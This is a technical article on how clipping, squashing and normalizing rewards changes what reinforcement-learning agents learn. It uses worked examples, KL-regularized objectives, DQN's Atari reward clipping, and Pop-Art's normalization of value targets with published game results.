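# Reward clipping, squashing and normalization in reinforcement learning and their effects on behavior

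## Rewards, returns and which changes to them matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. In many systems that play video games, control robots or answer questions in natural language, engineers change the task's original reward before the learning algorithm receives it. They cut off large values, pass the reward through a curve that flattens out, or divide it by an estimate of its usual spread. They do this mostly to keep learning stable, since settings that suit rewards near 1 can fail badly when a reward of 400 arrives.

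Some of these changes affect only how fast and how smoothly the agent learns, while others alter which behavior the training favors, sometimes unintentionally.

### A robot at a fork

A mining robot stands at a fork between two tunnels. The left tunnel gives no reward on the first step and a nugget worth 4 on the second, and then the episode (one complete run of the task) ends. The right tunnel gives a flake worth 1 on each of three steps, and then the episode ends. The robot can also stand still, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it at the fork.

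This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the model by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The past matters only through the current state, a restriction that becomes important below.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the left tunnel has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the right tunnel has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Standing still forever has a return of 0.

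A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a value function estimates the expected return from a state under a given policy. If the robot picks a tunnel by tossing a fair coin, the value of the fork is the average of the two returns, 3.155. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state: +0.445 for left and −0.445 for right. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others, so this robot will gradually move toward always taking the left tunnel, which is the best policy.

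An agent has to learn its values from experience. Suppose the robot's estimates are 3.155 for the fork and 4 for the inside of the left tunnel, and it walks left. The reward of 0 plus the discounted estimate of what follows, 0.9 × 4, gives a target of 3.6. The temporal difference (TD) error is the gap between the target and the old estimate, 0.445. The algorithm then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way toward the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 3.155 to about 3.2. The TD error equals the advantage here because, with exact value estimates, an action's TD error averages out to its advantage. Both also grow in proportion to the rewards, so rewards on an unexpected scale disrupt the training of a neural network whose learning rate was tuned for a different scale.

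### Three operations and where they act

Clipping replaces every number beyond a limit with the limit, so with a limit of 1, both 4 and 400 become 1. Squashing passes the number through a smooth increasing curve that flattens for large inputs. Some curves have a ceiling, such as tanh, which never exceeds 1, while others, such as a signed logarithm, keep growing but ever more slowly. In the flat region of a curve, called saturation, a large change in the raw reward barely changes the transformed one. Normalization divides the number by an estimate of the spread of recent data, often after subtracting the mean.

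Where the algorithm applies the operation matters a good deal. The most direct place is the reward at each step, which DeepMind's early Atari agents clipped. With a limit of 1, the robot's nugget is worth only as much as a flake. The left tunnel then returns 0.9 and the right one still returns 2.71, so the best policy switches from left to right.

Clipping the whole return is different from clipping individual rewards. With a limit of 3, the left tunnel's return falls from 3.6 to 3, which is still more than the right tunnel's 2.71, so the robot still prefers the left. With a limit of 2, both returns become 2, and the robot has no reason to prefer either tunnel.

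*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several forms of change inside the value estimate. The usual target is r + γv, where r is the reward and v is the estimated value of the next state. One can transform the reward alone, g(r) + γv, the next value alone, r + g(v), or the whole target, h(r + γh⁻¹(v)), where h squashes the target and h⁻¹ first undoes the squashing of the next value. In the last form, the network stores compressed numbers, but the rewards still add up on their original scale. This preserves the ranking of actions when nothing is random, as at the fork, but may not preserve it under randomness, because averaging squashed numbers gives a different result from squashing their average.

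The last place to make a change is the advantage. Normalizing the robot's two advantages turns +0.445 and −0.445 into +1 and −1. If the nugget were worth 400, the raw advantages would be about +179 and −179, but the normalized ones would still be +1 and −1. Normalization keeps the direction of the update but not its size. The same is true in GRPO, a method for training language models that normalizes scores within a group of answers to the same prompt.

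### Scaling, shifting and the length of an episode

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds for any environment. With rewards ten times as large, the robot's left tunnel has a return of 36 and the other has 27.1, so left is still better.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step can change which policy is best, because an episode of T steps gains c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which depends on T. If T is the same whatever the agent does, all policies gain equally and their ranking stays the same. At the fork, however, the robot controls T. With c = 1, the left tunnel returns 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the right one returns 5.42, but standing still forever returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy is never to enter a tunnel. Standing still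 is best whenever 10c exceeds the left tunnel's return of 3.6 + 1.9c, which happens for any c above about 0.44.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of an agent in a grid world that loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Shifting the reward from −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. Normalization can do similar damage. Subtracting the mean from a reward that is always −1 makes it 0 everywhere, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

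Such a constant can also arise unintentionally when a system learns its reward from human judgments about which of two stretches of behavior is better, as many systems do. If the two stretches are equally long and the model of those judgments compares summed rewards, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the comparison, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can decide whether ending an episode is desirable when episodes vary in length. One solution it gives is to let finished episodes continue forever in a dummy state with reward 0, which fixes the zero point. Researchers have often made all episodes the same length instead, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this problem may be part of the reason.

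One kind of addition is safe even when episode lengths vary. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over an episode, the discounted terms for intermediate states cancel. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the inside of the left tunnel has potential 2 and everything else 0, the robot gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on entering and loses 2 one step later, which discounts to 1.8. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this "potential shaping" preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that no other addition to a transition's reward is safe without further assumptions about the environment, apart from positive affine changes (multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this converse.

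The theorem applies to tasks that continue forever, but potential shaping also explains why a constant bonus causes problems in tasks that end. In an endless task, a bonus of c per step is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. A terminal state must have potential 0, so the same formula would pay c/(1 − γ) on the final step, which is 10 instead of 1 in the robot's case. The larger payment makes up for the future bonuses the robot loses by finishing. A constant bonus leaves it out and so penalizes finishing, which the designer never intended. When the payment is included, the three options return 13.6, 12.71 and 10, and left is best again.

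Non-linear changes have no such guarantee. The table gives the returns of the robot's three options under each kind of change, with γ = 0.9 throughout.

| Change | Left | Right | Stand still forever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 2.71 | 0 | Left |
| Every reward × 10 | 36.0 | 27.1 | 0 | Left |
| Every reward + 1 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 10 | Stand still |
| Every reward clipped at 1 | 0.90 | 2.71 | 0 | Right |
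| Square root of every reward | 1.80 | 2.71 | 0 | Right |
| Square root of the return | 1.90 | 1.65 | 0 | Left |

A non-linear change to the rewards can happen to leave the best policy unchanged, but one has to know the environment to tell. Clipping the robot's rewards at 3.5, for example, would leave the left tunnel ahead, and only limits below about 3 reverse the choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many changes preserve the best policy in one particular environment, but which ones do depends on that environment's dynamics. They also showed that only positive affine changes to the return preserve every preference between gambles over whole episodes.

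### Gambles, concavity and the certainty equivalent

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return, regardless of how widely outcomes vary around it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 11 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The gamble gives 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximizes the average takes it, although many people would want the agent to take the certain reward.

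A concave function, such as the square root, bends downward, so each further unit of input adds less than the one before. For an agent that maximizes the average square root of its reward, the sure option is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble is worth ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66, so the agent takes the 5.

The certainty equivalent measures how strongly the agent dislikes the gamble, in the original units. It is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. If the agent maximizes the average of a function u, the certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(average of u). For the square root, the average of u is 1.66, so the certainty equivalent is 1.66² ≈ 2.75, half the gamble's average. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average and risk-seeking if it is above. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a more lopsided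 lottery, a 5% chance of 1000, with a sure 50. Both have an average of 50, but under the square root the lottery's certainty equivalent is only 2.5.

Clipping from above is also concave. With an upper limit of 5, the 11 becomes 5, so the gamble averages 2.5 while the sure reward stays at 5. Clipping from below is convex. If rewards cannot fall below −1, a sure loss of 2 counts as −1, while an even chance of losing 10 or nothing counts as −0.5 on average. The agent then chooses the gamble, which loses 5 on average, over the sure loss of 2.

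The amount of curvature over the range of the actual rewards decides how risk-averse the agent is, so the scale of the rewards matters. A common choice in the theory of risk is the exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − exp(−αx))/α. As *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) explains, a positive α sets the degree of risk aversion and a negative one makes the agent risk-seeking. For small α, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average minus α/2 times the variance. With α = 0.01, the gamble between 11 and 0 has a certainty equivalent of 5.35, so the agent accepts it over the sure 5. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten and α stays the same, the gamble between 110 and 0 has a certainty equivalent of about 40.6, so the agent takes the sure 50 instead. Multiplying rewards by a constant is therefore harmless only if no fixed curve, such as a squashing function, is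 applied afterward.

Applying a concave function to each step's reward can favor different behavior than applying it to the total, even when there is no risk. In the table, taking the square root of every step's reward moves the robot to the right tunnel, because it favors many small rewards over a single large one. Taking the square root of the return leaves the robot on the left, because an increasing function cannot change the order of outcomes that are guaranteed.

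Transforming each reward and transforming the return can also lead to different choices about risk. In one example without discounting, an agent chooses between a gamble and a safe option. The gamble uses a single coin toss to decide whether each of the next eleven steps gives a reward of 1 or 0, while the safe option gives a reward of 1 on each of five steps. Taking the square root of each reward changes nothing, because every reward is 0 or 1, so the agent takes the gamble for its average return of 5.5. If the square root is applied to the total instead, the agent chooses the safe option, which scores about 2.24 against an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Shrinking large individual rewards therefore gives no general protection against a risky total.

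Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward for individual steps can reproduce a concave function of the total. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order, then the return of one is a positive affine function of the return of the other. That rules out the exponential, the logarithm and the other standard risk-averse utilities. Their intuition is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. If the square-root agent has collected nothing, it prefers the sure 5. If it has collected 100, the sure option gives √105 ≈ 10.247 and the gamble averages 10.268, so it gambles. The robot may be in the same state in both cases, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action would then be the same in both.

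The theorem covers all possible trajectories, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward may exist in a particular environment, such as one shaped like a tree. Designing that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would not produce the same behavior in another. A more general solution is to include the running total of rewards in the state. Without discounting, the agent can then receive the increase in u(total so far) at each step, and these increases add up to u of the final total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the added quantity a "stock" and proves that expected-utility objectives reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning in this way, subject to a condition on discounting.

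### When the objective has a second term

Everything so far about scaling assumed that the agent maximizes reward and nothing else. Many modern systems add a second term. Training a language model by reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, typically the same model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, ref) is the average, over answers drawn from the policy q, of log(q/ref). It is 0 when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective is

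average reward − β × KL(q, ref),

where the weight β sets the price of departing from the reference.

Doubling the reward changes the objective from average reward − β × KL to 2 × average reward − β × KL, which equals 2 × (average reward − (β/2) × KL). The factor of 2 in front does not affect which policy is best, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The same reasoning applies to any second term that does not grow with the reward.

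For the KL penalty the best policy has an explicit form. It gives each answer y a probability

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs little beyond the fact that KL is never negative. Solve the formula for the reward, r(y) = β log(p(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective of an arbitrary policy q. The terms with ref cancel and leave

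β log Z − β × KL(q, p).

The first part does not depend on q. The second is 0 when q equals p and negative otherwise, so p is the unique best policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a terse answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and the terse answer gets a reward of 0 and the detailed one a reward of 1. At β = 1, the best policy gives the detailed answer 23% of the time. This rises to 45% if the reward for detail doubles to 2 or if β falls to 0.5. With the original rewards and β = 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the policy because the normalizing constant Z cancels it, so the rewards affect the policy only through their difference divided by β.

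The formula is the same whether the reward r comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, scaling up the reward means treating the same evidence as stronger. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

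An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, is equivalent to a penalty for diverging from a uniform reference policy. For k possible actions, that divergence is log k minus the entropy, so penalizing divergence rewards entropy. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that scaling the reward leaves ordinary optimal policies unchanged but can change entropy-regularized ones.

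When a policy acts over many steps, as a language model does when it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a soft value replaces the reward in the formula. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives it as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference policy might finish the text. As β approaches 0, the soft value approaches the highest reward among continuations to which the reference policy gives some probability. A larger β gives less weight to good continuations that the reference policy rarely produces.

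The formula also limits how much a bounded reward can change the policy under a KL penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training to the optimum can multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most exp(1/β). That is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so how much the bound restrains the policy depends on β.

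## Reward clipping in Atari games

The best-known form of reward clipping comes from DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari 2600 games from screen images. DeepMind trained it in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that turns dozens of these games into test problems for reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is the change in the game's score. In Pong the score changes by one point at a time, but in other games a single event can add hundreds or thousands of points.

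Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one design to work on all seven games they tried without tuning it for each. Their network estimates the return that would follow each joystick action. Each update is proportional to the TD error, so if the estimates start near 0, a reward of 1,000 changes the network's weights about a thousand times as much as a reward of 1. A learning rate small enough for rewards of 1,000 would be far too small for Pong, where each point gives a reward of 1 or -1.

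The problem appears even in tiny environments. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a simple agent on a chain of nine states and multiplied all the rewards by the same constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. After 5,000 training steps, the agent still did much worse when the constant was far above or below 1.

Mnih and colleagues solved this by setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, leaving rewards of 0 unchanged. This limited the size of the errors, so one learning rate could serve all the games. They warned that clipping could also hurt performance, because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". When they tested the trained agents on the real scores, DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert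 on three.

DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. This differs from the 2013 rule only for fractions such as 0.3, which the 2013 rule would raise to 1 and the 2015 rule would leave unchanged. Atari scores change by whole numbers, so the two rules are the same in practice. The 2015 version also clipped the TD errors, a separate operation with different effects. Another reason for clipping rewards, given in *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018), is that DQN's estimates can diverge if the targets vary too much. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, clipped rewards keep every return between −100 and 100.

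### Counting events instead of points

Clipping counts every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so the clipped return is the number of steps on which the score rose minus the number on which it fell, with later steps discounted. Hessel and colleagues describe an agent trained this way as maximizing the frequency of positive rewards instead of their sum. The table shows how clipping affects three choices, ignoring discounting.

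| Choice | Option | Average points | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small items or one large one | Five items worth 10 each | 50 | 5 |
| | One item worth 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A sure gain or a gamble | 1 point for certain | 1 | 1 |
| | 10% chance of 100 points | 10 | 0.1 |
| A sure loss or a gamble | Lose 1 point for certain | −1 | −1 |
| | 10% chance of losing 100 points | −10 | −0.1 |

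In the first choice, an agent that has time for only one of the options should take the 1,000-point item, but an agent trained on clipped rewards takes the five small ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, five small items on successive steps are worth 4.9 when the first one arrives, so the agent would pass up an immediate 1,000 points and wait up to about 158 steps for the first small item. This is roughly ten seconds of play, since the agent usually repeats each action for four frames and the games run at 60 frames per second. Clipping does much less harm if the agent has time to collect everything, because the large item still adds 1 to the clipped return.

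In the second choice, the gamble is worth ten times as much as the sure point on average, but only a tenth as much after clipping. Only the probability of scoring matters, so raising the prize from 100 points to a million would not change the gamble's clipped value. The gamble's certainty equivalent falls from 10 points to 0.1, which makes the agent extremely risk-averse about gains. Clipping makes the agent risk-seeking about losses, so it takes the gamble in the third choice.

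Clipping can also make an agent favor a gamble that loses points on average. Suppose an action gains 1 point with probability 0.6 and loses 100 points with probability 0.4. It loses 39.4 points on average, but its average clipped reward is +0.2, so the agent would choose it over doing nothing.

### Bowling

Pohlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified version of the Atari game Bowling in which an episode consists of a single throw. The raw reward is the number of pins that fall, so the best policy knocks down the most pins on average. After clipping, knocking down one pin and knocking down all ten both give a reward of 1. Any policy that always hits at least one pin is then optimal, and once the agent has learned one, improving its aim earns no more reward.

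In the full game, clipping can make good throws earn less reward than poor ones. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements, and an extended version of it. They report that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. A perfect run of strikes ends in one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking pins down a few at a time gives many separate rewards. A strike also ends the player's turn after one throw, so the player loses the chance to score on the second. An agent that knocked down exactly one pin with each of its twenty throws would finish with only 20 points but would receive a reward for every throw.

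Published Bowling scores fit this account. Pohlen and colleagues list 30.0 for Rainbow and 17.6 for Ape-X DQN, a version of DQN that gathers experience from hundreds of copies of the game at once. In the same table, random play scores 35.2 and an average human scores 161. Their own agent, which learned from raw rewards, scored 216.3.

The gap doesn't measure the effect of clipping alone, because Pohlen and colleagues also gave their agent recordings of an expert human player and raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, which lengthens its planning horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000. Later results show that the recordings are not necessary. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists a Bowling score of 196 for R2D2, a DeepMind agent trained without human demonstrations. According to *Acme* (2020), R2D2 squashes its value estimates instead of clipping rewards.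 But R2D2 also has a memory and trained on 10 billion frames, fifty times the usual 200 million.

The planning horizon may also explain the low scores in Bowling. Hessel and colleagues trained an agent without discounting. It did very poorly on most games but beat both Rainbow and Ape-X in Bowling. This agent also learned from unclipped rewards, so either change could account for its Bowling score. The one-throw example shows that clipping removes the incentive to hit more pins, but it is less certain how much clipping contributes to the low scores in the full game.

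Evidence from other games is weaker still. In Kangaroo, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They blame this mainly on a lack of exploration and suggest that clipping may have made it worse, since it would make any larger reward for changing level equal to the others. In Bank Heist, their agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out. They list such loops as a problem separate from clipping, although an agent trained on clipped rewards has little reason to leave a loop for a larger but rarer reward. Removing clipping also changes how agents play Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot, as the next section describes.

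### An experiment that removed clipping

Comparisons between published agents can't isolate the effect of clipping, because the agents differ in too many other ways. Hessel and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on 57 Atari games. Their agent used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a value function together. It learned how far ahead to plan and how long to repeat each action, and it handled the scale of rewards with Pop-Art, which keeps the raw rewards and normalizes the value targets.

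Hessel and colleagues then compared three versions of this agent that differed only in how they treated rewards. One kept Pop-Art, another clipped rewards instead, and the third learned from raw rewards. They trained each version separately on every game for 200 million frames. For each game, they averaged the scores of eight runs with different random seeds. They put these averages on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%, and tracked the median across the games.

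The version with raw rewards did very poorly, even though it had some protection against large rewards: its optimizer adjusts to the recent size of the updates, and a further limit capped each one. Pop-Art did far better, and clipping did better still, with what Hessel and colleagues call "a significant edge" over Pop-Art. They show the gap only as learning curves and do not quantify it. Clipping was the only hand-designed Atari rule in their study that clearly beat its adaptive replacement.

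Pop-Art, however, scored significantly higher on several individual games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent was stuck with a poor policy. A median can hide such failures, because a complete failure lowers it no more than a score just below the median does. The experiment therefore supports clipping as a default for a large collection of Atari games, but provides little evidence about whether clipping suits any particular game.

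Hessel and colleagues also tested their agent on 28 simulated control tasks, where the fully adaptive agent did much better than an agent with all the usual Atari rules, including clipping. The two agents differed in several design choices, and clipping rewards at 1 had no effect because all rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1. The result is therefore not evidence against clipping.

### Why counting events often works

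Clipping's advantage over Pop-Art can't come only from handling the scale of rewards, because Pop-Art handles that too. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping also helps because the frequency of rewards is a very good guide to playing well in many Atari games. A player who breaks more bricks or shoots more invaders usually has a higher score, whatever each brick or invader is worth. In Pong, clipping changes nothing because every point already counts as 1 or −1.

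Counting events may also make learning easier. With raw rewards, a rare 1,000-point event produces errors a hundred times as large as a common 10-point event, so a few lucky events can dominate the updates. Clipping gives both events the same weight, so the agent gets a steadier signal from things it can already do often. Hessel and colleagues mention exploration and willingness to take risks as other ways changed rewards could affect learning, but their experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

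The advantage may also come partly from weaknesses in Pop-Art. When Pohlen and colleagues used Pop-Art in their agent, it performed significantly worse than with their method of squashing value estimates. They suspect that large rewards arrived before Pop-Art's running statistics had adjusted, which could cause destructive changes to the network. The problem may be milder in other agents, because theirs saw expert play from the start and so encountered large rewards unusually early. Even so, clipping needs no statistics and works from the first step.

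Clipping also protects against faulty rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues found that when the score in Asterix reaches one million, the emulator resets it to zero and gives the agent a reward of minus one million. Video Pinball and Defender have the same kind of bug. An agent trained on raw rewards would receive a huge penalty for reaching a very high score, and a single update could do serious damage. Clipping reduces the penalty to minus one, the same as for losing one point.

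These benefits depend on the game. Clipping works well when frequent scoring and high scoring require the same skills, and badly when the agent has to give up small rewards to earn a large one. Because researchers report raw scores, they can see when an agent's clipped return keeps rising while its score stays flat, which means the agent is getting better at the clipped task but not at the game.

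### Clipping in current Atari research

Clipping is still common in Atari research, but it is no longer universal. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) includes a table that lists clipping as on by default in several widely used libraries: Gymnasium, Dopamine, and the code that CleanRL shares with Stable-Baselines3. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, for a newer tool that runs many Atari games in parallel, also gives clipping as the default. However, the guide's recipe for reproducing Gymnasium's standard preprocessing turns clipping off, which implies that Gymnasium itself does not clip rewards, contrary to Castro's table. EnvPool, which also runs games in parallel, leaves clipping off unless the user turns it on, and then applies the 2013 rule.

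Recent papers also vary in whether and how they clip rewards. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) clips training rewards to between −1 and 1. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports raw game scores, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) turns clipping off for its Atari experiments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method for training policies.

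Castro argues that researchers should state choices such as reward clipping, because they change the problem the agent solves. A reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 may come from very different situations in a game, and clipping hides that difference from the agent. If one paper clips rewards and another does not, a difference between their scores may come from the objective rather than the algorithms.

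## Pop-Art: normalizing value targets instead of clipping rewards

Pop-Art rescales the value targets that the network learns to predict, which preserves the differences in reward size that clipping discards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) so that one DQN-style agent could learn every Atari game from its real score. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

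### One update, step by step

In Pop-Art the network's output n(s) is in normalized units. The agent's actual estimate of the return from a state s is

v(s) = σ × n(s) + μ,

where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. The network's last layer computes n(s) = w × h(s) + b from the features h(s) that the earlier layers extract. (DQN has a separate output for each action, but the arithmetic is the same.) When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm does three things:

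1. It moves the statistics toward the new target. With a step size β between 0 and 1, the mean becomes (1 − β)μ + βY. The algorithm updates the average of the squared targets in the same way, and σ² is that average minus the square of the mean.
2. It adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect of the new statistics. It multiplies w by σ/σ_new and sets b to (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new, which leaves v(s) exactly as it was in every state.
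3. It takes an ordinary gradient step that moves n(s) toward the normalized target, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

Suppose that μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, and a target of 1,000 arrives. The mean rises to 100. The average squared target rises from 1 to about 100,001, so σ becomes √(100,001 − 10,000), or about 300. The network has a single feature, with w = 0.5 and b = 0. In state A the feature is 1, so the estimate is 0.5. In state B, where the large target arrived, the feature is 2, so the estimate is 1.

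If the algorithm skipped the second step, the new statistics would change A's estimate to 300 × 0.5 + 100 = 250, although the agent has learned nothing about A. With the second step, w becomes 0.5/300 ≈ 0.0017 and b becomes −100/300 ≈ −0.333. The normalized output for A is then about −0.332, which converts back to the original estimate of 0.5. The estimate for B is still 1. In the third step, the normalized target for B is (1,000 − 100)/300 = 3, so the network has to correct an error of 3.33 instead of 999.

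Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the second step on a simple prediction task. A small network had to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into their values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a low learning rate to cope with these outliers, so it barely improved between them. Normalizing the targets without adjusting the last layer allowed a learning rate ten times as high, but each outlier spoiled the predictions for ordinary numbers. Full Pop-Art used the same higher rate without spoiling those predictions and did much better than either method.

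Normalized targets are bounded because the new target enters the statistics before the gradient step. Let d be the gap between the target and the old mean. The gap to the new mean is (1 − β)d, and the new variance is (1 − β)σ² + β(1 − β)d², which is at least β(1 − β)d². Dividing the square of the new gap by this minimum gives (1 − β)/β, so the normalized target is at most √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value. For β = 0.1 the limit is 3, which the example almost reaches, and a target of a million would also normalize to about 3. For β = 0.0001 the limit is just under 100.

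The bound holds whatever the rewards are, but it is loose when β is small. Normalized targets are typically around 1, so the first very large reward can still cause an error about a hundred times the usual size. This is consistent with Pohlen and colleagues' suspicion that large early rewards damaged their Pop-Art agent. A larger β tightens the bound but makes the scale change sharply with each unusual target.

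Normalization matters most for the earlier layers. If all targets double, the errors double and the last layer's weights eventually double. The updates to earlier layers depend on the errors multiplied by these weights, so they become four times as large. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent, Pop-Art has the same effect as leaving the targets alone and dividing the updates to the earlier layers by σ².

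### Why the objective stays the same

Pop-Art doesn't change the rewards, and the agent converts its estimates back into points before using them to compute the next target. It therefore still learns expected returns in points. The robot at the fork would still learn 3.6 for the left tunnel and 2.71 for the right one. A 10% chance of 100 points would still be worth 10, so Pop-Art doesn't add the risk aversion or the preference for frequent small rewards that clipping causes.

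Pop-Art can also subtract the mean μ from the target harmlessly, because it adds μ back before the agent uses the estimate. Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which behavior is best, because the total subtracted depends on the length of the episode.

This argument is about what the agent would learn with enough training and a large enough network. The scale still affects which errors the network corrects first, and the agent can learn much worse even if its objective is unchanged.

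### Results on 57 Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. The first clipped rewards and TD errors as usual, the second clipped neither, and the third clipped neither but used Pop-Art. For every game, they then measured the typical size of the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the network's weights.

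Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical gradient sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit all the games. Clipping reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude. Part of the remaining spread came from differences in how often games give rewards. With Pop-Art, the span was less than two orders of magnitude, from roughly 1 to 20.

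Pop-Art and clipping scored similarly overall, with Pop-Art doing at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. On the human-normalized scale from the previous section, van Hasselt and colleagues report a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34% in favor of Pop-Art. The table shows that the differences in individual games were often much larger.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
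|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The reported mean is hard to reconcile with the raw scores in the paper's appendix. The drop in Video Pinball alone lowers the average over 57 games by about 315 percentage points, while the gains in all the other games together raise it by only about 100. The median isn't very informative either, because the middle game by the same raw scores is Pitfall, where neither agent scores above zero. The count of 32 games is the most reliable of the three figures, and it supports the modest conclusion that Pop-Art can replace clipping without an overall loss.

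In Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command, the Pop-Art agent scored lower than random play. An agent that maximized its real score would do at least as well as random play, so these look like failures of learning.

### Ghosts and motherships

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but the agent trained on clipped rewards was indifferent between them. The Pop-Art agent, trained on the true rewards, learned to hunt ghosts and nearly doubled the score.

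In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot the mothership, which earns many points and takes the player to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. The Pop-Art agent seemed to play more purposefully, but it scored 4,870, compared with 8,339 for the clipped agent.

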